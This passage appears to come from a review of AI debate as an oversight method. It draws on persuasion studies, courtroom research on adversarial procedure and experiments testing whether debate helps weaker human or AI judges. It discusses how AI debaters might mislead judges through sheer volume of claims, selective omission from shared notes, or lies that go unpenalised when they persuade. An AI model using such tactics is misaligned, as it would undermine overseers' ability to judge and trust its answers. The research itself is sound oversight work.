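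Later models have done better at changing people's minds. In four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 18,978 written conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters chose the policy positions themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and earned more for being more persuasive. Even so, no human persuader's estimated effect was larger than the AI systems' average.

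The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance.

Making the AI write shorter messages more slowly worked better. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

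The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims were generally more persuasive. The coached debaters don't fit this pattern very well. The figures on coaching suggest they made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slowed AI. They may have chosen better claims or been better at something else.

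*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a similar pattern in experiments in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with 19 AI models. Models that put more facts into their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring the answers to the listener made little difference.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People also seemed almost unable to notice inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Policy debaters gain from volume because the rules treat a dropped argument as true. Volume seems to have persuaded the people in these experiments too, although they were under no such rule.

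When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, calls the set-ups contrived. He also thinks the researchers made too much of a charity donation test, because nobody could give more than £1. In that test, talking to an AI increased the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser increased it by about 7p. Simon mainly doubts whether persuaders can get people's attention in the first place.

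These objections matter for elections and advertising, but less for AI debate. An AI debate is deliberately artificial, and its judge has agreed to pay attention and usually decides soon afterwards.

A bigger limitation is that none of this research measured judge accuracy. Researchers counted wins or measured changes of opinion, whereas in oversight experiments with experienced human debaters they have scored verdicts against known answers. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders also had no opponent to point out false claims. A human debater writing 54 words at a time could hardly have answered 37 claims, but a second AI could have. The reader would then have faced nearly 600 words in each exchange, or about 3,800 in a conversation of average length, and would still have had to work out which AI to believe.

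## Evidence from courts

A verdict can be right or wrong, unlike the result of a debating tournament, because a defendant accused of a stabbing either did it or did not. Trials also include an opponent with the time and motive to expose false claims, which Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders lacked. But there is rarely an independent way to check a verdict, so researchers have studied invented cases whose facts they control, and real cases in which chance decided who got which lawyer.

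### Two ways to run a trial

In adversarial procedure, which is usual in England and the United States, the parties gather the evidence and their lawyers question the witnesses. The encyclopedia article *Adversary System* describes the tribunal as relatively passive. In inquisitorial procedure, which is usual in continental Europe, the court takes charge of finding the facts and the judge asks most of the questions.

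Real courts differ less than the labels "adversarial" and "inquisitorial" suggest. Diamond and Zeisel pointed out in 1977 that European prosecutors and defence lawyers also oppose each other. These lawyers mostly suggest what evidence to hear, and they may ask further questions after the judge has finished. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) think it is a mistake to define the difference by who gathers the facts. They put more weight on how the parties prepare a case and obtain evidence from each other, how involved the judge is, and how the court examines witnesses.

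An adversarial trial is a fair model of debate, but an inquisitorial trial is a poor model of consultancy, because an investigating judge has no assigned side, while a consultant may have been told to argue for the wrong answer. Comparing the two kinds of trial therefore tests debate against a neutral investigator, which is a harder test than comparing it with consultancy. In theory either system could do better, since the parties know more but the investigator is impartial. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) modelled this trade-off in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* and found that neither system was always better.

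### Law students investigate a stabbing

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in an invented case. Two old friends, Adams and Zemp, had been gambling heavily together. In a tavern, Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether self-defence justified the stabbing.

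The students bought facts about the case from the experimenter in five rounds, and each fact cost more than the one before. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. The researchers told half of the students to represent one of the two men and said that a favourable verdict would increase their pay. They told the other half to help the judge decide fairly and accurately, and these students' pay did not depend on the verdict. The researchers also told each student which instructions the opposing attorney had, and controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought were favourable.

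Supporters of adversarial procedure expect partisans to investigate more thoroughly than neutral investigators. The students acting as partisans did so only when the facts they found were mostly unfavourable to their side. When facing another partisan, these students bought 27.5 facts on average, compared with 17 for partisans whose facts were mostly favourable. Neutral students bought between 19 and 24 facts, whatever they found.

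The partisans reported almost no facts that hurt their clients, while the neutral students reported a nearly representative sample. When the facts were evenly balanced, two opposing partisans gave the judge a balanced picture. When the facts favoured one side by 75 to 25, those the judge heard from the partisans favoured it by only about 64 to 36.

The difference in effort is enough to explain this. The weaker side has about 7 helpful facts (a quarter of 27.5), and the stronger side has about 13 (three quarters of 17). If each side shows only what helps it, the weaker side supplies about 35% of what the judge sees, compared with 25% if both had made equal effort. In Froeb and Kobayashi's earlier coin-flipping model, the jury reached the right estimate because the two sides, unlike here, spent the same amount.

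When both attorneys were partisans, only the weaker side gained. When a partisan faced a neutral attorney, the balance shifted by roughly 10 percentage points towards the partisan's client, whether the client's case was strong, weak or evenly balanced. This suggests that it is risky to pair an AI debater trained to win with a critic that isn't.

Rivalry also didn't produce more information, as the judge received about 18 to 20 different facts under every arrangement. Lind and colleagues still saw some value in helping the weaker side, because the first facts that investigators find may be unrepresentative, and a determined side that is losing will keep looking. If the first facts are representative, this extra searching leads the judge to underestimate the stronger case. Even then the stronger side kept a clear lead, so the distortion would mainly affect cases that are close or require overwhelming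 proof.

Diamond and Zeisel doubted that real lawyers would work hardest on their worst cases. Each student had only one case, but a busy public defender might settle a hopeless case and spend the time on another. The students also only selected facts, without making speeches or questioning witnesses. The experiment therefore shows how partisanship affects the evidence presented, but it doesn't test most of an advocate's skills.

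### A biased judge and two voices

Thibaut and Walker collected this experiment and several related ones in *Procedural Justice* (1975). Another of their experiments, as Diamond and Zeisel describe it, tested whether hearing two sides protects a judge from preconceptions. The researchers first read half of the participants a series of similar cases in which the conduct was usually unlawful. Everyone then heard 50 short statements about a new case, 25 for each side. Some participants heard all 50 from one person, and the others heard 25 from a prosecutor and 25 from a defence lawyer.

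The earlier cases made people more willing to convict, but the effect was smaller when two people shared the presentation. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners discount what a partisan tells them and are less skeptical of someone who seems neutral. The last speaker also had more influence, which is a reason to vary the speaking order in AI debates.

The statements were deliberately balanced, so the case had no correct verdict. In the experiment, hearing two speakers made people rely less on what they had heard beforehand. Whether that makes them more accurate depends on whether the earlier information was true.

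### The party with something to hide

In an experiment published in 2000, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek designed a dispute in which one party, "Mr. Right", deserved to win and the other, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose. The two parties controlled the evidence in the adversarial version while a referee listened, whereas in the inquisitorial version the referee controlled the inquiry and the parties were witnesses.

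The better procedure depended on who knew about the fact that would discredit Mr. Wrong. When only Mr. Wrong knew, the inquisitorial referee uncovered more and decided more accurately. When Mr. Right had a clue about it, the adversarial procedure did better. Mr. Right has a motive to expose the fact either way, but he needs a clue to have some idea of what to ask.

Two copies of one AI system start with the same knowledge, which resembles the case with the clue. But the copy defending the wrong answer has planned its own argument and may know of a weak step that its opponent would need a long search to find. An obfuscated argument is worse, because neither the debaters nor the judge have any clue where the flaw is.

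Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, separately examined disputes in which the decisive fact never came out. Hyun Song Shin's theory predicts that adversarial judges should do better than inquisitorial ones in these disputes, by holding silence against the party more likely to have evidence. In the experiment, the inquisitorial referees were more accurate, and the adversarial ones tended to divide the stake equally. That inference from silence is subtle, and the adversarial referees apparently did not make it reliably.

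### Feeling fairly treated

Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects invariably prefer adversarial procedure, whatever system their own country uses. Thibaut and Walker's students in the United States, England, France and Germany all chose it. Other participants chose it even before they knew which side of the dispute they would be on.

Thibaut and Walker also studied which features of a trial people liked. Participants in a mock trial were more satisfied when there were two attorneys instead of one, when their attorney worked for them and not for the court, and when they could choose the attorney. Among observers, only the number of attorneys affected satisfaction.

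None of these features makes the verdict more accurate. A litigant can reasonably value having someone speak for him even if he loses a case he should have won, and courts need losing parties to accept their decisions. When people use debate to supervise AI, the same preference could do harm if it led them to trust an answer because the debate looked like a fair hearing.

### How much difference the lawyer makes

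We can't learn much about how skill affects verdicts by comparing the records of good and bad lawyers, because famous lawyers can choose their cases and rich clients can hire the lawyers they want. A few public defenders' offices assign cases at random, which lets researchers avoid this problem.

*The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) studied 11,866 felony cases that the public defender's office in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, distributed among 76 lawyers. Clients of a lawyer ranked at the 90th percentile by results were 14 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than clients of a lawyer at the 10th. A defender with ten years in the office reduced the average time behind bars by 17% compared with one in the first year. The rank of the lawyer's law school made no clear difference. *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment*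 (Abrams and Yoon, 2008) found that adding the lawyer's identity to the recorded features of the case and the defendant doubled the share of variation in sentence length that could be explained. Some of the variation remained unexplained, so the doubling does not show that the lawyer mattered as much as the facts of the case.

Murder cases in Philadelphia provide a test with higher stakes. Since 1993, a public defender organisation has taken every fifth murder defendant who cannot afford a lawyer. For the other four, a judge appoints private lawyers, whom the county pays. Anderson and Heaton's *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012) compared 480 defendants first assigned to the public defenders with 2,677 first assigned to appointed lawyers.

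| Outcome | First assigned to appointed lawyers | First assigned to public defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% |

These figures understate the effect of having a public defender, because many defendants changed lawyers. Some had to leave the public defenders' office because of conflicts of interest, and others hired private lawyers. By the formal arraignment, public defenders represented 59.2% of the first-assigned group and 15.5% of the rest. The one-in-five rule therefore changed the type of lawyer for about 44 defendants in every 100. If that lowered the overall rate of life sentences by 6.7 percentage points, it must have lowered the rate among those 44 by about 15 points (6.7 ÷ 0.437).

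Using a fuller version of this calculation, Anderson and Heaton estimate that public defenders lowered the chance of a life sentence by 62%, expected time in prison by 24% and the murder conviction rate by 19%. The conviction estimate is the least secure, because the difference in the table could easily be due to chance and scaling it up in the same way gives a reduction of only about 9%. The rest of the 19% depends on statistical adjustments for other differences between the groups.

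The public defenders also had advantages other than skill. They worked in salaried pairs, with investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses. An appointed lawyer received a flat $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial, however long the preparation took. In comparable federal cases, the median was 436 hours. The public defenders' clients also pleaded guilty more often, so some of the benefit probably came from better bargains with prosecutors, where no judge or jury was weighing the arguments. Anderson had worked for the public defenders' organisation from 1996 to 2004.

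### Why better results may not be truer results

If two lawyers get very different results from the same mix of cases, the results depend on more than the facts. Better lawyers may still make verdicts more accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 defendants are guilty, and with poor lawyers, 60 of the guilty and 10 of the innocent are convicted, so the court makes 30 mistakes. Better lawyers reduce convictions from 70 to 60. The number of mistakes falls to 20 if the ten extra people acquitted are all innocent, but rises to 40 if they are all guilty. The conviction rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether better lawyers made the court more accurate.

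Neither Anderson and Heaton nor Abrams and Yoon knew which defendants were innocent, and there is no correct sentence length they could have used for comparison. Newer research has the same limit. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) rate court-appointed lawyers in a large Texas county by how much each one raises the chance that a case ends in dismissal. This is a good measure of a lawyer's success, but it doesn't show whether the client committed the crime.

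The better lawyers in Philadelphia may have brought verdicts somewhat closer to the truth. The appointed lawyers had so little reason to prepare that they probably missed real evidence, and an investigator who finds an alibi witness helps the court as well as the client. This argument is weaker for the most skilled lawyers, because a lawyer who has already found all the useful evidence can improve only by presenting it more persuasively.

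These studies also vary the gap in skill between the two sides, rather than the skill of both sides together. The prosecutors faced both good and bad defence lawyers, so the results show what happens when one side improves. Shinall's *Slipping Away from Justice* (2010) found that the prosecutor's skill affected outcomes more than the defence lawyer's. Nobody has randomly assigned excellent lawyers to both sides of some cases and mediocre ones to both sides of others, then checked the verdicts against independent proof of guilt. That experiment would come much closer to testing the truth advantage.

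### Experts who are supposed to be neutral

Courts often ask experts about matters that a jury cannot assess, such as how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In the United States the parties usually hire these experts, and critics have long suspected that the experts favour whoever pays them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that records of real trials can't settle this, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them.

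Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided the problem by deceiving their participants. They paid 108 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders on two standard risk scales, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Big Think, everyone scored the same four files from old cases.

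Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was about 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The differences were larger on a psychopathy checklist, which requires judgements about traits such as remorse, than on a scale based mostly on facts from the offender's record.

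Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts still did not see themselves as biased after the researchers sent them their scores. They were sincere, so cross-examining them about their honesty would achieve little. Asking them to show how they had scored each item might work better. An AI debate would face a similar problem if debaters could call other models as expert witnesses and tell those models which side they were helping.

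Litigants also mislead themselves. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. People who learned their side before reading the file made self-serving predictions of what a judge would award, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus. Of these pairs, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned their sides after reading the file.

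Since the file was the same, the order must have changed how people read it. Competitive debaters also come to believe their assigned side within minutes. Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff later found that asking litigants to list the weaknesses of their own case brought the two sides' predictions much closer together. The same exercise had worked in Perkins's four-week course. An AI judge that adopted the winner's view of a case while reading the opening speech might judge better if it were asked to list the weaknesses of that view, or if it read the evidence before hearing from either debater.

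### How often verdicts are right

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel made the best-known attempt to measure how reliable juries are. For *The American Jury* (1966), they asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases. The jury was more lenient than the judge in 19% and harsher in 3%. In 2005, Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues published a study that repeated part of this work with more than 300 trials in four American jurisdictions and found nearly the same rate of agreement.

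Agreement gives an upper limit on accuracy. If each case has one correct verdict, then somebody was wrong in the 22% of cases where judge and jury disagreed, so their average accuracy was at most 89%. If their mistakes were unrelated and equally common, each was right with probability *p*, where

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.78

This gives *p* = 87%. But judge and jury heard the same lawyers, so their mistakes are probably related. A misleading closing speech that convinced both would raise agreement. Some disagreements, however, may not be mistakes, since the judge sometimes knew about evidence the jury never heard, and the two may have had different ideas of reasonable doubt.

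Samuel Gross and colleagues tried to measure errors more directly, using American death sentences because these cases get more scrutiny than any others. The Austin Chronicle's *Death Row Study* (2014) reports that courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004. Reviews that began in the same period, while the prisoners still faced execution, exonerated 107 of them. The researchers estimated from these figures that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death were innocent.

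Dividing 107 by 7,482 gives 1.4%. This is too low because most prisoners leave death row without dying there or proving their innocence. Usually a court changes the sentence to life imprisonment, and lawyers then search less hard for mistakes. Gross's team therefore used a method from medical research that helps estimate how long patients survive even though some drop out of a trial, as Scientific American's *Many Prisoners on Death Row are Wrongfully Convicted* explains.

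Suppose that courts sentence 1,000 people to death and exonerate 20 in the first ten years. Then 500 have their sentences reduced, and 20 of the remaining 480 are exonerated in the next ten years. Simple division gives 4%. The survival method instead asks how many would have been exonerated if everyone had remained under threat of execution for the full twenty years:

1 − (1 − 20/1,000) × (1 − 20/480) = 6.1%

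The method assumes that the people who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. If courts reduced sentences partly because they doubted guilt, the true rate would be higher. Some innocent people also fail to prove their innocence after decades of trying, though a few of those exonerated may have been guilty. In remarks quoted by the Death Penalty Information Center, Gross concluded from the estimate that more than 200 innocent people sentenced to death since 1973 remained undiscovered. He said most of them were now serving life sentences and had been forgotten.

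*Frequency and Predictors of False Conviction* (Gross and O'Brien, 2007), an earlier paper by part of the same team, gave a lower estimate of at least 2.3%. Both estimates are far above the 0.027% for all felony convictions that Justice Antonin Scalia once cited, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *In a More Rational World, 4.1 Percent of People Sentenced to Death*. The comparison is loose because people rarely re-examine ordinary felony convictions and Gross's team did not claim that their estimate applied outside capital cases.

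Subtracting the 4.1% from 100% doesn't give the accuracy of capital trials, because the estimate leaves out guilty people whom juries acquitted and depends heavily on whom prosecutors charge. If 95% of defendants were guilty, a jury that convicted everybody without considering the evidence would have a false conviction rate of 5%. The 4.1% is good evidence that argument before a jury, even with a very high standard of proof, lets a substantial number of errors through. It doesn't measure how many errors the argument prevented, or whether more skilful lawyers on both sides would have prevented more.

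### What courts add to argument

Courts do not leave the advocates to themselves, and most of the rules that restrain them could have some counterpart in AI debate.

Before a trial, disclosure rules let each party demand some of the other's evidence. The encyclopedia article *Discovery* says the usual reason is to prevent surprise, or "trial by ambush". Block and colleagues' experiment suggests a stronger reason, which is that disclosure can give Mr. Right his clue. Adversarial procedure did worse when he had no clue, but better when he had one. A developer could go further than any court and show each debater the other's private notes. This would help only if the notes were honest, and training debaters to win might teach them to leave out the damaging parts.

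Some debate protocols have a form of cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of its opponent. Unlike that copy, a human witness has usually guessed where the questions are leading. But questioning can also discredit an honest witness. In *Cross Examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2021) quote the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's warning that a cross-examiner may "make the truth appear like falsehood". In their model, allowing cross-examination leads to worse decisions unless the witness's own side can question the witness again afterwards. An AI debater should likewise be able to reply after its opponent questions it.

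Witnesses who lie under oath risk prison, but lawyers' arguments are not testimony, so perjury law does little to stop lawyers from misleading with a selection of true facts. Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins tested penalties for lying in a 2008 experiment in which two competing experts advised people choosing an answer. Competition alone made the experts truthful enough to improve people's decisions, and a penalty for lying or a threat of verification improved those decisions further. In AI debate, debaters are penalized only for lies that fail to persuade the judge. Developers could add a separate penalty and thoroughly investigate a few statements chosen at random, so that a debater could never be sure which lies were safe. This would still require statements that somebody can check with enough effort.

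Judges keep certain evidence from the jury, often because jurors would give it too much weight. Exclusion works badly once jurors have noticed what they are supposed to ignore. For example, American juries are not allowed to hold a defendant's silence against him, but Diamond and Zeisel observe that nobody has found a way to stop them from thinking about it. Developers can avoid this problem with an AI judge by deleting a passage before the judge reads it. But somebody has to decide which passages are misleading. In court, a trained judge who understands the evidence makes that decision. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues avoid this difficulty by limiting the length of their critic's output rather than its content.

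The burden of proof determines the outcome when the judge remains unsure. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. A developer could similarly refuse to act on an AI's claim that a potentially dangerous step is safe unless the judge is nearly certain. This leads to fewer false approvals and more false refusals, but it does not help the judge tell a sound argument from a clever but unsound one. It also assumes that the judge's confidence is a reliable guide to the truth, yet a debater skilled enough to move a judge from 50% to 80% confidence in a false claim may be able to move the judge to 95%.

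Appeals are probably the easiest court safeguard to copy in AI debate, since a developer can run the same debate a hundred times before different judges. Repetition removes random errors but not the errors that the judges share. Human appeal courts have a similar weakness, because they mainly look for legal mistakes and seldom hear the witnesses again. Exonerations often depend on evidence from outside the original argument, such as a DNA test or another person's confession. A developer could also reopen old verdicts when new facts or a more capable judge became available, but training would already have rewarded the arguments that won.

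## Experiments on whether AI debate helps a weaker judge

Researchers can test AI debate on questions with known answers, which lets them check every verdict against the truth, as courts rarely can. In most of these experiments, they tell ordinary AI models which side to argue but don't train them to win debates. The results therefore show how debate works at the models' existing level of skill.

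### Hidden information

According to Carro and colleagues, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. Debate did help in later experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Akbir Khan and colleagues, in which the debaters could read a story that the judge could not see.

This kind of advantage is an information gap. Debate can narrow it fairly easily, because a judge who hasn't read the story learns something from every accurate quotation. An ability gap is harder to overcome, because the judge can see everything the debaters see but can't work out what follows from it. People supervising very capable AI systems will probably face both.

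In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tested debates between AI models, with weaker AI models as judges. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, the judge did better after a debate than when answering alone. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

### People who start with the wrong answer

Carro and colleagues wanted judges who already had opinions, about half of them wrong, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges had no strong opinions before the debate. They collected verdicts from 507 people on ten technologies that most people know little about. Some believed, for example, that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and then read a debate about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only paid for research into them. Two copies of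 Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides in three turns of up to 100 words. One pointed to Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

In the main debate experiment, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) had the right answer before the debate and 53 (57.6%) had it afterwards. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Of 80 people who talked to a single consultant, 41 were right before and 39 afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

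These groups are small. The 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so by itself it doesn't show that people did better than chance after the debate. That group also started unusually badly, which left more room to improve. But two more groups read a debate alone before discussing it with others. Of the 324 people in all three groups, about 48% were right before the debate and 59% after. Fifty-eight people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it. These results are much better evidence that debate helped, though someone who is right 59% of the time is still not a very good supervisor. Keeping only the verdicts of people who were at least 85% confident raised accuracy to 75%, but left 28% of the verdicts.

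Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people had stronger opinions. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed claims such as whether homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking airborne particles. Two copies of GPT-4o debated the claims and could cite scientific sources, and the judges could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

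For judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. About half of this difference arose because consultancy made them less accurate, lowering their accuracy by 7.5 points, while debate raised it by 6.9. When a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time. Sceptics in the same position kept it 60.9% of the time, perhaps because they were also more sceptical of the consultant. Among sceptics, final accuracy was only 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

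The experiment was also a milder test of prejudice than it might seem, because the two groups' opposing views of the pandemic had not led to very different accuracy. Before any debate, the sceptics judged 62% of the specific claims correctly and the mainstream group 64%. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

### A consultant who is usually right

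In both experiments, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A real chatbot is right much more often, and people know this. In *open consultancy*, the AI chooses which answer to defend, so a judge can do quite well by simply believing it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that researchers should use open consultancy as the baseline. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and a person knows a fifth of the answers for certain. By answering those and copying the AI on the rest, the person gets 80% right (20% + 80% × 75%), beating the AI without evaluating any of its arguments. Recchia and colleagues suspect something like this happened in an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged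 fewer messages with the chatbot were more often right, and those who exchanged none did best.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. For half of them, GPT-4 also wrote a list of things to look up to help check that answer. This group got 73% right and the other group got 74%. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so the participants could have done as well by copying its answers.

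The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. A debate opponent might have found the contradiction for them, but the main experiment had no opponent. In a preliminary experiment with an older chatbot, people who saw one short argument for each answer got 73% right, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the chatbot alone. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, including Recchia, have since studied debate itself in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

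Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using any oversight method did better than people using open consultancy with a leading AI model. With AI judges, debate has beaten open consultancy in a version of this test.

### When a critic is worth hearing

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* and a longer paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the debaters say what they actually concluded. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition has no critic. The judge sees the whole problem in both conditions, so the debaters are more capable than the judge but have no information it lacks. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles that require working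 out a rule from examples of coloured grids.

Many of the proposers' solutions were right, so a judge could score well by accepting everything. The researchers therefore used a measure called macro-F1, which averages two scores, one for spotting correct solutions and one for spotting incorrect ones. Each score is

F1 = 2*T* / (2*T* + *M* + *W*)

where *T* is the number of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies, *M* the number it misses, and *W* the number it wrongly puts in that category. If 60.8% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 60.8%. Its F1 is 0.756 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

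In *When does debate help a weak judge*, debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, though one of these gains fell to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The other two pairings showed no clear change. A reader objected that a judge can score higher on this measure by giving a more even mix of verdicts, even if it is guessing. For example, if half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts 90% of them at random scores about 0.40, and one who accepts half at random scores 0.50. But guessing doesn't explain the whole gain here, because judges in the three successful pairings accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before.

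Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B debated and the smaller gpt-oss-20B judged. When the judge reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the debaters had said. Since the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, the judge gained nothing by relying on it.

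Both conditions held in all three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. In June 2026 Elasky and colleagues added a test on mathematics and described the pattern instead as a minimum level of ability that the judge must reach. Five pairings are too few to choose between these explanations.

The gain also depends on how good the judge is alone. When the researchers replaced one judge with a larger model, macro-F1 without a critic rose from 0.69 to 0.81, but with a critic it stayed at about 0.84, so debate's lead shrank from 14 points to 3. In the successful pairings, a judge that heard the critic did about as well as the critic itself, so a judge whose own ability was closer to the critic's had less to gain.

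Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, adding the later speeches changed only 1–6% of verdicts, so a developer who only wants a verdict could save money by stopping after the first message. In the theoretical debate about prime numbers, by contrast, all the benefit came from the later rounds. Elasky and colleagues note that later speeches might still be useful in training.

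However, the critic in this experiment was free to be honest, since nobody told it to attack good solutions or defend bad ones. The experiment shows the value of a capable second opinion, but it didn't test whether a judge can spot a skilled liar. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) worry that rewarding models for persuading the judge can pull them away from the truth. They propose moving further from a contest by having the models work together to resolve their disagreements.

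### AI judges compared with people

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates about technology to AI judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, these judges did as follows:

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
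| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were too large to attribute to chance. Most of these models had probably met the relevant facts in training, so they had much less to learn from a debate than people did. Gemma is a very small model and may have been unable to follow the argument. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the ability gap is neither very small nor very large, but people, who presumably faced the largest gap, did benefit.

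The researchers then instructed the AI judges to hold true or false beliefs about each technology. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 stick more closely to whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% with false beliefs and rose from 91% to 93% with true ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did correct some false beliefs, and its accuracy in those cases rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions asked the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it for a good enough reason. A model that stayed wrong may have been following the first of those instructions.

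Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other characteristics of their human judges. These imitation judges were 78.5% accurate after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without this information. But the debaters were also GPT-4o, so this is limited evidence about weak judges supervising stronger systems.

An experiment in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the ability of both debaters and judges, using questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did no better or worse against the judge. The debater result is what one would expect if both debaters improve together and the truth advantage stays the same. The researchers found this promising, but the more capable judges may have already known more of the answers. The researchers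 also assumed that the two debaters would genuinely oppose each other.

### Panels of judges

Voudouris and colleagues had argued that diverse juries might protect debate from a judge's systematic errors, and Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel. For the human panels, they took the majority verdict of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to confident people raised the final figure to 65%.

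This is roughly the accuracy three people would achieve together if each was right 60% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated. Discussing the question for three to ten minutes did not make people more accurate. They were right 63% of the time beforehand and 62% afterwards.

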